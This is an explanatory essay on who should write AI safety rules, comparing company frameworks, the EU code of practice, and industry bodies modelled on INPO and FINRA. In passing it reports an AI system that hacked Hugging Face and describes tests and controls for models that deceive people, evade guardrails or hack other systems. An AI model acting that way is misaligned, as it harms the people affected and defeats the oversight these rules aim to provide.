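# Who should write the rules for AI: outsiders or the companies that must follow them

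## Who writes the rules for AI, and how their rules can be compared

Legislatures pass some of the rules for artificial intelligence, usually in general terms. Much of the detail about what an AI company must test, publish or refrain from doing comes from the companies themselves, industry groups, engineers' societies, technical standards bodies, academics, campaign groups and government-appointed experts. People disagree about which of these should write the rules. A regulated actor, meaning a company or professional whose conduct the rule constrains, tends to know the technology best but also gains most from a lenient rule. An outsider, whom the rule does not bind, has less to gain from leniency but often knows less about the technology.

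### Two documents for one company

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, follows some rules written by outsiders and some it wrote itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on when its models are too dangerous to train or release and what it will do then. The policy names capabilities that call for stronger precautions, such as the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For models that can do this, Anthropic promises to filter their use, control access, reward outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protect the models from theft. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

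Anthropic has also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary way to show compliance with part of the EU AI Act. Nine people who do not have to follow the code wrote its chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write its own safety framework and prescribes the contents: risk tiers, criteria for calling a risk acceptable, the safeguards each tier would need, an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and a statement of who in the company is responsible for what. The signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and must reassess the framework at least every twelve months once the model is on the market.

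Here, the author of a rule means whoever decides its wording. Anthropic's board can amend the Responsible Scaling Policy on its own. Anthropic was free not to sign the code, but its board cannot amend it.

When Anthropic announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it described the frameworks in the code as building on its own policy, so the outsiders may have settled the wording of a requirement that one of the regulated companies had helped to invent. Officials have described the drafting in different ways. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, credits "independent experts in a multi-stakeholder process", while its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" (quoted by IAPP in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*). Both can be right,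 because many people can take part in a process without settling any wording. Everyone except states is usually in this position in international AI governance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes governments deciding whom to admit and then mostly consulting them.

### The kinds of author

Individual companies write safety frameworks and internal standards. Anthropic's policy is one example, and Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives another, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Companies also write rules together. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM were among the founders of the Partnership on AI, which issues guidance on topics such as synthetic media and the release of large models. Pasqua points out that the Partnership has no authority to supervise anyone.

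Professional societies write rules for individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018 and told members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. Members are regulated actors only in part, since their employers usually decide what gets built.

Standards bodies produce technical standards that any organisation can adopt. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Academics and civil society (rights groups, consumer bodies, unions and other non-commercial groups) write declarations and model rules. The University of Montréal's Montréal Declaration of 2018, for example, drew on recommendations from citizens. Finally, governments appoint experts to write rules. Appointed experts wrote the EU code, and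 the EU's High-Level Expert Group wrote ethics guidelines in 2019 that Pasqua treats as a source of the AI Act's later requirements on transparency and accountability.

When companies write their own rules, this is usually called self-regulation. Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, defines it as businesses specifying their own rules, monitoring their own conduct and enforcing compliance without direct interference from the state or civil society. He adds that the rules must restrain the firm in the public interest, because otherwise any management manual would qualify.

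The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal devised a common map for such schemes. *The Governance Triangle* (2009) places states, firms and non-governmental organisations at the three corners of a triangle. *International regulation without international government* (2010) divides the triangle into seven zones. One actor dominates the schemes in each of the three corner zones, two actors share those in each of the three zones between the corners, and all three have a significant part in those in the central zone. Anthropic's policy belongs in the company corner and the Montréal Declaration near the non-governmental one. The EU code belongs somewhere in the middle, closer to the state corner, because the Commission chose its authors and the Commission's AI Office deals with the signatories.

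The triangle fits imperfectly, and academics have no corner of their own. Steurer counts scientists and think tanks among civil society, which seems fair for a university declaration but less so for a professor commissioned by a government. He also objects that the triangle covers only formal standard-setting and so misses informal pressure, such as boycotts and campaigns, through which outsiders can steer a company without writing any rules. A scheme's position on the triangle also sums up its whole operation, from negotiating a standard to enforcing it, so it doesn't show separately who wrote the rules.

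### What authorship is not

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework | EU code, safety chapter |
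|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the wording | Anthropic | Anthropic | Experts whom the Commission appointed |
| Who asked for it | Nobody with power to require it | California's legislature | The EU, through the AI Act |
| Who checks compliance | Anthropic, with reviewers it selects | California | The AI Office |
| Legal position | Voluntary | The law requires it | Voluntary means of meeting a legal duty |

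Anthropic wrote the first two texts, and much of their content overlaps, but the legal position changed between them. Anthropic cited this change as a reason to support SB 53, since a company could no longer quietly drop such commitments once its models grew more capable or competition increased.

Who pays the people who write or review the rules is a separate question. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. A reviewer who depends on the client for work may be lenient. For reviews of its risk assessments, Anthropic therefore excludes anyone with a financial stake in the company, and says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. The same concern applies to people who write rules, since a campaign group or university centre that depends on industry grants is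 less of an outsider than it appears.

Legal force is the hardest of these to pin down. Soft law sets out expected conduct that no government directly enforces. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places it at one end of a continuum, with statutes and treaties at the other. The EU code is soft law, but the duties behind it are legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance through other means. Signing gives a company an easier way to do so, though Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. This is co-regulation in the narrow sense, in which the law sets duties and private parties write the details under public supervision. Steurer uses the term more broadly for any joint steering by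 government, business and civil society, including schemes with no law behind them.

Few rules have a single source. Outsiders wrote the EU code, but it requires companies to write further documents of their own. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a specimen safety framework written as if by an imaginary developer. It based the framework mainly on the EU code and secondarily on a survey of what companies' existing policies have in common. *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code that the UK government would then hand to a global standards body for development. The European Commission invited AI companies, civil society and academics to help draft a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content (*Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Regulated companies also influence legislators. In *We Must Pace the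 Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for AI legislation that would bind Anthropic, the company he runs.

### Four measures

**Strictness** is how much a rule demands, how specifically, and how little discretion it leaves. It can be judged by comparing texts side by side. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, sets measures from the EU code next to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Such a comparison covers only what is on paper, and it quickly goes out of date. The table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

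**Uptake** is whether the people or companies addressed by a rule adopt it and then act on it. Adoption is easy to check. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole EU code, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft; xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. It is much harder to check whether a company acts on a rule it has adopted, and often only the company knows. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which few outsiders could have found out for themselves.

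**Adaptability** is how quickly and how well an author revises a rule when the technology or the evidence changes. Version histories show how quickly a rule was revised, but not whether the revisions improved it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. After the late tests, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the testing worse. The company may have been learning from experience or loosening a rule it had just broken, and I doubt that the dates alone could show which.

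**Legitimacy** is the grounds on which people accept, or ought to accept, an author's authority to make a rule. Surveys can measure whether people accept it, but whether they ought to is a matter for argument. Tallberg and colleagues suggest judging both the procedure that produced a rule and its results against ideals such as democracy and justice. The record of who took part is evidence about the procedure. In *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all public and private AI ethics documents came from rich, powerful countries and multinational companies. A long list of participants does not prove that a procedure was legitimate, since some of the critics they review suspect that public consultation mainly serves to approve what experts and elites already preferred.

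A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose ten companies each contribute a tenth of some risk. A strict rule would remove 80 per cent of the risk at any company that adopted it, but only one does, so the total falls by 8 per cent. A laxer rule would remove 20 per cent, and eight companies adopt it, so the total falls by 16 per cent. The effect also depends on which companies adopt a rule, as well as how many. If the one company that adopted the strict rule had accounted for half of all the risk, the total would have fallen by 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if every company had adopted the laxer rule.

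Anthropic's policy includes both its own plans and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that before running models that could automate AI research, a developer make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and its own most privileged insiders could not use them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a company that paused alone might let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. So the strictest parts of the policy do not firmly bind even Anthropic. They may still have an effect later if a legislature draws on them, as happened with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines.

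### Why a simple comparison misleads

If outsiders' rules turned out to be stricter on average than companies' rules, the difference might not be due to who wrote them. Nobody assigns authors to rules at random, and whatever led a company to write one rule and an outsider another may also explain the difference between the rules. This selection problem affects all four measures.

AI rules from different sources differ partly in the subjects they cover. One of the studies that Schiff and colleagues review found that companies' AI principles emphasize collaboration more than security and privacy. Another found that public-sector and private-sector documents differ on where solutions should apply. An average across such documents therefore partly reflects which topics they cover.

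The threat of law matters at least as much. Steurer argues that apparent business initiatives are usually strategic moves to ease or pre-empt regulation by someone else. Companies wrote the rules in all his examples, but the rules still differ a good deal. European plastics associations facing possible legislation produced Vinyl 2010, which he classes as a comparatively hard agreement. Major cement companies let each member set its own carbon targets. American chemical makers responded to falling public esteem with Responsible Care, a programme that required very little of its members. He does not test whether the legal threat caused these differences, but it is at least as natural an explanation as any difference between the companies. Outsiders' rules can also influence companies' rules. The American forestry industry launched its own certification standard in 1994 in response to the Forest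 Stewardship Council's more demanding one.

The same caution applies to the EU code's signatures. The AI Act already bound the companies, and signing offered them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The twenty-one signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many companies would have adopted the same text, written by the same people, if the Act had not existed.

Comparisons are better when the rules cover the same company, the same risks and the same year but have different authors. Anthropic's policy and the EU code come close to this. But they are not independent, because the code's drafters could read the earlier company frameworks, and the companies have revised their frameworks since the code appeared. Such borrowing would make the texts more alike, so a small gap in strictness would be weak evidence that who writes the rules doesn't matter.

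## The case for rules written by AI companies

AI companies had been publishing safety frameworks for nearly two years when the EU code appeared in July 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the earliest to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with such a document by December 2025. No law required the first frameworks. Legislatures have moved more slowly, and their plans can go out of date before they pass anything. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in 2026 that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

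The companies' case is that they can write rules quickly, that they know their own systems well enough to write workable ones, and that people are more likely to keep rules they regard as theirs. The claim about speed is the easiest to check.

### What the companies know

Suppose a rule requires companies to test every model for dangerous biological skills before release. Someone has to choose the test questions, decide how hard testers should try to draw the skill out (a weak attempt may miss it), and set the score that should delay the release. Making these choices well depends on experience with models that are not yet public. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that outside evaluators get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.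 It adds that the people able to test these models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector.

The same knowledge helps companies set deadlines that testers can meet. After running its own tests, Anthropic decided that three months between rounds was too short. An outsider who had written the three-month rule would have had to decide whether to take the company's word for this.

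At least one government body accepts much of the argument. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing institute, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. It offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

The argument shows that whoever writes the rules needs what the companies know. It gives less support to the claim that the companies must decide the wording, because an outsider can consult them. Companies also don't always act on what their staff know. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball writes that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went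 ahead without adequate security checks.

### How an industry comes to share norms

A rule that a company regards as its own may affect what staff do when nobody is checking. Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), described how this could happen across a whole industry. They called the result an industrial morality, a set of publicly stated principles and practices that define right conduct in the industry and that its members hold one another to.

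Written principles give managers the words to criticise habits that everyone had taken for granted. Companies then make particular people responsible for the principles, and those people argue for them in meetings where decisions would otherwise depend on cost and deadlines. When companies report their progress to each other, they can see which of them are behind. If all this works, a manager eventually follows the rule because competent companies do and it would be embarrassing to be caught not following it, whereas a manager can treat a fine as the price of breaking the rule.

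Gunningham and Rees took seriously the charge that industry self-regulation is often a charade, and they thought it usually needed government and other outsiders in the background to work. Their main examples were the American chemical industry, whose record is mixed, and nuclear power.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association that could play this role. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founding announcement, says the Forum will use its members' technical and operational expertise to advance tests and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. This work could supply the shared vocabulary, though the nuclear industry's association went much further and sent inspectors.

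### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and they caught the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

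Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account of how the American nuclear industry responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The companies that ran nuclear plants concluded that the public would not distinguish good operators from bad ones, so a second accident at the worst plant could shut down the whole industry. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined.

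INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. For about two weeks the team watches shifts in the control room, follows maintenance crews and interviews managers. It compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which aim at excellence and so exceed the legal minimum. The plant's owner must submit a plan to fix each problem the team finds. INPO also grades the plant and reveals the grades at the annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant must face peers whose businesses that plant endangers. Between inspections INPO collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons, which addresses the failure of communication before Three Mile Island.

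A poor grade is embarrassing, and it also costs the plant's owner money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which expects them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Because the insurer is a mutual, the other operators also share the cost if a plant they tolerated has an expensive accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, backs both with its power to shut a plant down. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the plant for years and its managers had resisted. In 1987 the Commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company that its senior management was at fault, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure apparently achieved little there until the regulator acted.

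Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry during the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and it is hard to separate the two effects. INPO and the Commission also both missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant INPO had been inspecting for two decades, found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Outsiders have trouble judging INPO's work because it keeps its plant reports confidential, which it says is necessary for candour. A campaign group sued to see reports that INPO had given to the Commission, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992.

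### Which of these conditions hold for AI

What happens at one leading AI company affects the others to some extent. The Hugging Face hack involved one company's system, but according to Duball it set off the push that led six companies to sign safety commitments at the White House. There are also far fewer leading AI companies than the dozens of companies that founded INPO, which should make it easier to notice who is cutting corners.

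But nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly held regional monopolies, so an operator in Illinois lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia to run its plant better. AI companies compete for the same customers, in what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". A company has a selfish reason to help a rival stay safe only if an accident at the rival would hurt it, through lost public trust and tighter regulation, more than it would benefit from customers who switch. Nuclear operators had almost no customers to gain this way. An AI company could gain more than it lost from a rival's ordinary mishap, though surely not from a catastrophe. So one would expect AI companies to cooperate more readily on the worst risks than on everyday ones, and to be guarded about sharing anything that would also help a rival build a better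 model.

INPO also covered every plant where an accident could have shut down the American nuclear industry. A similar group of American AI companies would leave out Chinese developers, some of which release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. An accident with one of those models could still lead to regulation of the group's members.

INPO's inspectors could draw on long experience of running reactors, and many had served in the nuclear navy. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that frontier AI has no settled science of assessment. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate may stop being accurate if the system later changes. Peer inspectors can still be useful, but they have fewer agreed standards of good practice to hold companies to.

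The insurance link is also missing. Duball reports that Anthropic warned, in the prospectus for its share offering, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of doubt about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. An insurer would struggle to price those risks, though an industry mutual could at least make its members pay for each other's worst losses. The EU's AI Office and California now have some regulatory authority over the largest developers, but no American federal agency has the nuclear commission's general power to close an unsafe operation, and President Trump opposes new federal AI legislation.

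### The revival of 2026

Hassabis published the most detailed recent plan for an industry body, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He asks the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation, under federal oversight. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because top researchers and large-scale tests are expensive.

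The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that passed certain thresholds on them as frontier-class. At first, developers of such models would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for skills in cyberattack and biological weapons, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safety guardrails. Once the tests had proved sound, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests often, "perhaps quarterly to start".

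Developers would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. So even the industry's leading proposal has the companies eventually give up part of the authorship. It would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called for a more "systematic" approach to regulation.

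The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Bloomberg report, published three days after the proposal, that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The plan went no further. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays The Information's account that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

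The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight.

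The companies' proposed standards body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting, and the certification of independent auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but as of early December 2026 they had not announced a launch or published a charter.

A separate agreement came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It also goes by the name of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

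- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

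The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the two-page commitment is mostly an outline, and the companies will write much of the detail. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says other questions remain unanswered.

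### What FINRA has that the AI plans lack

FINRA is a private body that writes rules for more than three thousand member firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA generally has to file proposed rules with the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

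As a safeguard, the board must also have more public governors, who come from outside the brokerage industry, than industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's attention shifts away from the public's priorities.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority plan | Joint Commitment |
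|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal supervision | The SEC reviews its rules and penalties | Yes | None | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Nobody at first; later, developers of frontier models sold in the US | Nobody | Nobody |
| Governance | Public governors outnumber industry | Board includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced | A committee of each company's own board |
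| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, no US deployment without passing | Not announced | None stated |

The companies' own plan resembles FINRA mainly in that an industry would pay for and run its own rule-maker. A body they set up by private agreement has only the powers its members grant it, and a member that dislikes a decision may be able to leave. A departure does more damage when there are few members. FINRA can lose one with little effect, but a body funded equally by three companies would lose a third of its budget if one left.

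Some of the differences would remain even with a federal supervisor. No FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, but tests of unreleased models would soon do so. A body with early access to every leading company's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

### Objections to an industry body

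Industry funding has a parallel in the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank that issued a bond paid an agency to rate it. The bank could switch agencies if one seemed likely to be strict, so agencies had a reason to be generous. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Defenders of an industry body can reply that companies couldn't switch if there were only one body, and that a board with a public majority can accept industry's money without following its instructions. This reply works fairly well for a body like FINRA. It is weak for the Joint Commitment, under which companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The Council would go further than a public majority and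 keep company money out of the writing of standards altogether.

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has published its own safety framework, and Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times quotes him as objecting to "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

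Testing costs much the same whatever the size of the developer. A $20 million review would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $20 billion a year, and 10 per cent at one earning $200 million. A large company might therefore favour a strict rule that it can easily afford. Developers who release their weights cannot recall or repair copies that other people have downloaded, so a rule that required developers to fix every serious flaw after release could amount to a ban on open weights.

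Hassabis anticipates part of this. His plan exempts every model below the frontier, including those of startups and universities, and gives open-source developers a voice on the board. The exemption protects most small companies, so the cartel charge seems overstated as a description of his plan. The exemption does not, however, protect a small company that catches up, the kind of rival incumbents have most reason to fear. The body would also choose the benchmarks that determine who is exempt, so the protection depends heavily on whether its largest funders could control that choice. The companies have not announced who will govern the Standards Authority.

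Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. American courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so an open process for writing safety tests would probably survive. An agreement to slow down development would be riskier, because cartels also work by limiting output. Federal supervision would help the companies here, since the Supreme Court held in 1975 that the SEC's close oversight shielded some activities of FINRA's predecessor from antitrust claims. The three companies give up their best argument for such protection by going ahead without a supervisor. They could still ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, or ask Congress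 for an exemption.

The remaining objection concerns enforcement. Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", and TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that reducing the risks requires robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Defenders answer that a voluntary start is better than waiting for a law that may not come. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said of the commitment that "this is a start", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. INPO also had no legal power to close a plant.

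But INPO could count on a regulator that did. If an AI company breaks a promise, the nearest American equivalent is probably the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

A voluntary body also cannot bind companies that do not join. Zuckerberg signed the Joint Commitment, but two weeks earlier *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that he had advised Trump against the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing. If Meta does not join the Standards Authority, it would be free to ignore the rules, however good they were.

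## The case for rules written by academics and civil society

The case for outsiders starts from a conflict of interest. The members of an industry body decide how strict their own rules will be, even though the body may be quick and well informed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the EU code's working groups, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the American think tank CSIS.

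### Judges in their own cause

The principle that no one should judge their own case is much older than AI. In 1610 an English court heard the case of Thomas Bonham, whom London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising medicine without its licence. The College kept half of such fines, and Chief Justice Edward Coke held that it could not judge a case to which it was also a party. He did not need to show that its officers were corrupt.

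A company writing its own rules is less of a problem than a company judging whether it has followed them, because anyone can read a published rule and object. But readers may not notice what the company has left out. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm, only $5 million of which the company would have borne through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguard is well worth having, but the company would lose $5 million by adopting it. Its managers might leave it out of their rules without being dishonest, because they may never have studied a harm that doesn't show up in their accounts.

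Company safety frameworks fit this pattern to some extent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. Almost all cover weapons and cyberattacks, but only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list unlawful discrimination as a risk. The EU code, which outsiders wrote, also covers risks to fundamental rights. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, since most wrote these documents about catastrophes and may deal with discrimination elsewhere.

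People affected by a technology can also know things that its developers miss. In 2018 California passed a bill to replace cash bail with a system that relied on software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters of such software tended to treat racial bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, recounts in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that a coalition including Black Lives Matter and an immigrant youth group disagreed. Arrest records depend on where the police look for crime as well as on who commits it. If the police have watched one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will get worse scores, and more of the same records won't help.

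### Ethics washing

Critics of company principles often accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using ethics to look responsible without changing what they do. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) distinguishes this from ethics lobbying, which is using a code of ethics to delay or weaken legislation. Critics can test a charge of ethics washing by comparing a company's principles with its conduct, but a charge of ethics lobbying requires some reason to think that a law would otherwise have come sooner or been stronger.

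Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, made both accusations. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data to DeepMind without a legal basis. Wagner thought ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy option for policymakers who could not agree on a law. He did not want to abandon ethical frameworks, but he set minimum conditions for taking one seriously. These included early and regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law.

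Wagner was just as suspicious of the European Commission, which was then preparing ethics guidelines based on rights that EU law already protected. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts the Commission appointed to write them, complained in 2019 of "ethics washing made in Europe". He had helped draft a list of AI uses that Europe should never allow, and the group had softened it after industry members objected. But the guidelines did not prevent a law. Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which bans some forms of social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list.

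Ochigame offers the best inside evidence about companies. The Media Lab belonged to the industry-founded Partnership on AI, whose staff drafted a statement on California's bail software in late 2018. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft legitimised a tool their research had led them to oppose. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, privately agreed, and wrote to a financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". Ito later met Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, and they discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Both men maintained that their original intentions had been nobler.

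These emails are good evidence of what some insiders believed, but weaker evidence that the Partnership changed any law. Its report, published in April 2019, set out ten minimum requirements for such software and concluded that they were largely unmet, which is harsher than Ochigame's account would suggest. California's voters then rejected the bail law in a 2020 referendum. Ochigame argues more broadly that companies promoted ethics because they could accept voluntary principles or mild technical rules, but not bans. Microsoft, for instance, lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring facial recognition to be tested for bias, while San Francisco and other cities were banning their own agencies from using it. That shows what Microsoft preferred, but no one knows whether Washington would otherwise have passed a ban.

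Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against dismissing moral argument because companies have misused the word "ethics".

### How companies influence other people's rules

Companies still have influence when outsiders write the rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how regulatory capture, in which rule-making is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate, might arise in American AI policy. They count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest, so successful lobbying alone does not qualify.

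In January and February 2024 Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Wei showed them a table of possible channels of influence, asked whether any were missing, and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two other members of the team then coded the transcripts independently. The experts most often named these channels:

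| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would cost America an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university labs and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
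| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers at AI companies as the only real experts |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Companies could also influence an outside author through some of these channels. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. An academic who accepts that the argument belongs there gives companies a considerable advantage from the start. So does an author who relies on a company's account of its own systems, because the company chooses what to disclose.

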